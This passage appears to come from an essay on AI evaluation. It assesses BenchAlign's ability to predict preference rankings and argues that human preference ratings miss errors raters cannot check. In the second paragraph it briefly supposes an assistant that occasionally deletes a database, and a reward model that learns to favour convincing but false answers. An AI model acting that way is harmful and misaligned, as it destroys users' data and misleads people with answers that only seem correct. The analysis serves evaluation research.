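The weights helped in every case, so the questions contained information about preferences that ordinary accuracy did not capture. But the correlations were always lower for models larger than those in training, and they fell sharply for the second helpfulness model. Part of the drop is probably because the large models span a narrower range, since metabench's correlations were also lower for them. Still, someone who had tested BenchAlign only on random models would have overestimated how well it predicts for larger ones. The method also needed about 1,000 models to work well, far more than a company could rank for itself.

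Preferences are a poor criterion for work that can't be graded because they reflect how good an answer seems. A reader who can't check a proof may prefer a clear but false one to a clumsy but correct one, and a reward model trained on her ratings will learn the same preference. A reward model for honesty has a similar problem if it can't distinguish true confident statements from false ones. An assistant that deletes a database once in a thousand otherwise pleasant interactions will still win most comparisons, so preferences can also miss rare but serious mistakes.

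*On the Measure of a Model* (2025) points out that models rank differently on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and on LMArena, where users vote for the answer they prefer. It treats this as evidence that such puzzles don't predict usefulness. But the votes could be the less accurate measure of usefulness, especially for work that voters can't check. An evaluator could give BenchAlign a ranking based on which models' bug reports later proved correct, rather than on preferences, and let it learn which planted bugs best predict that ranking.
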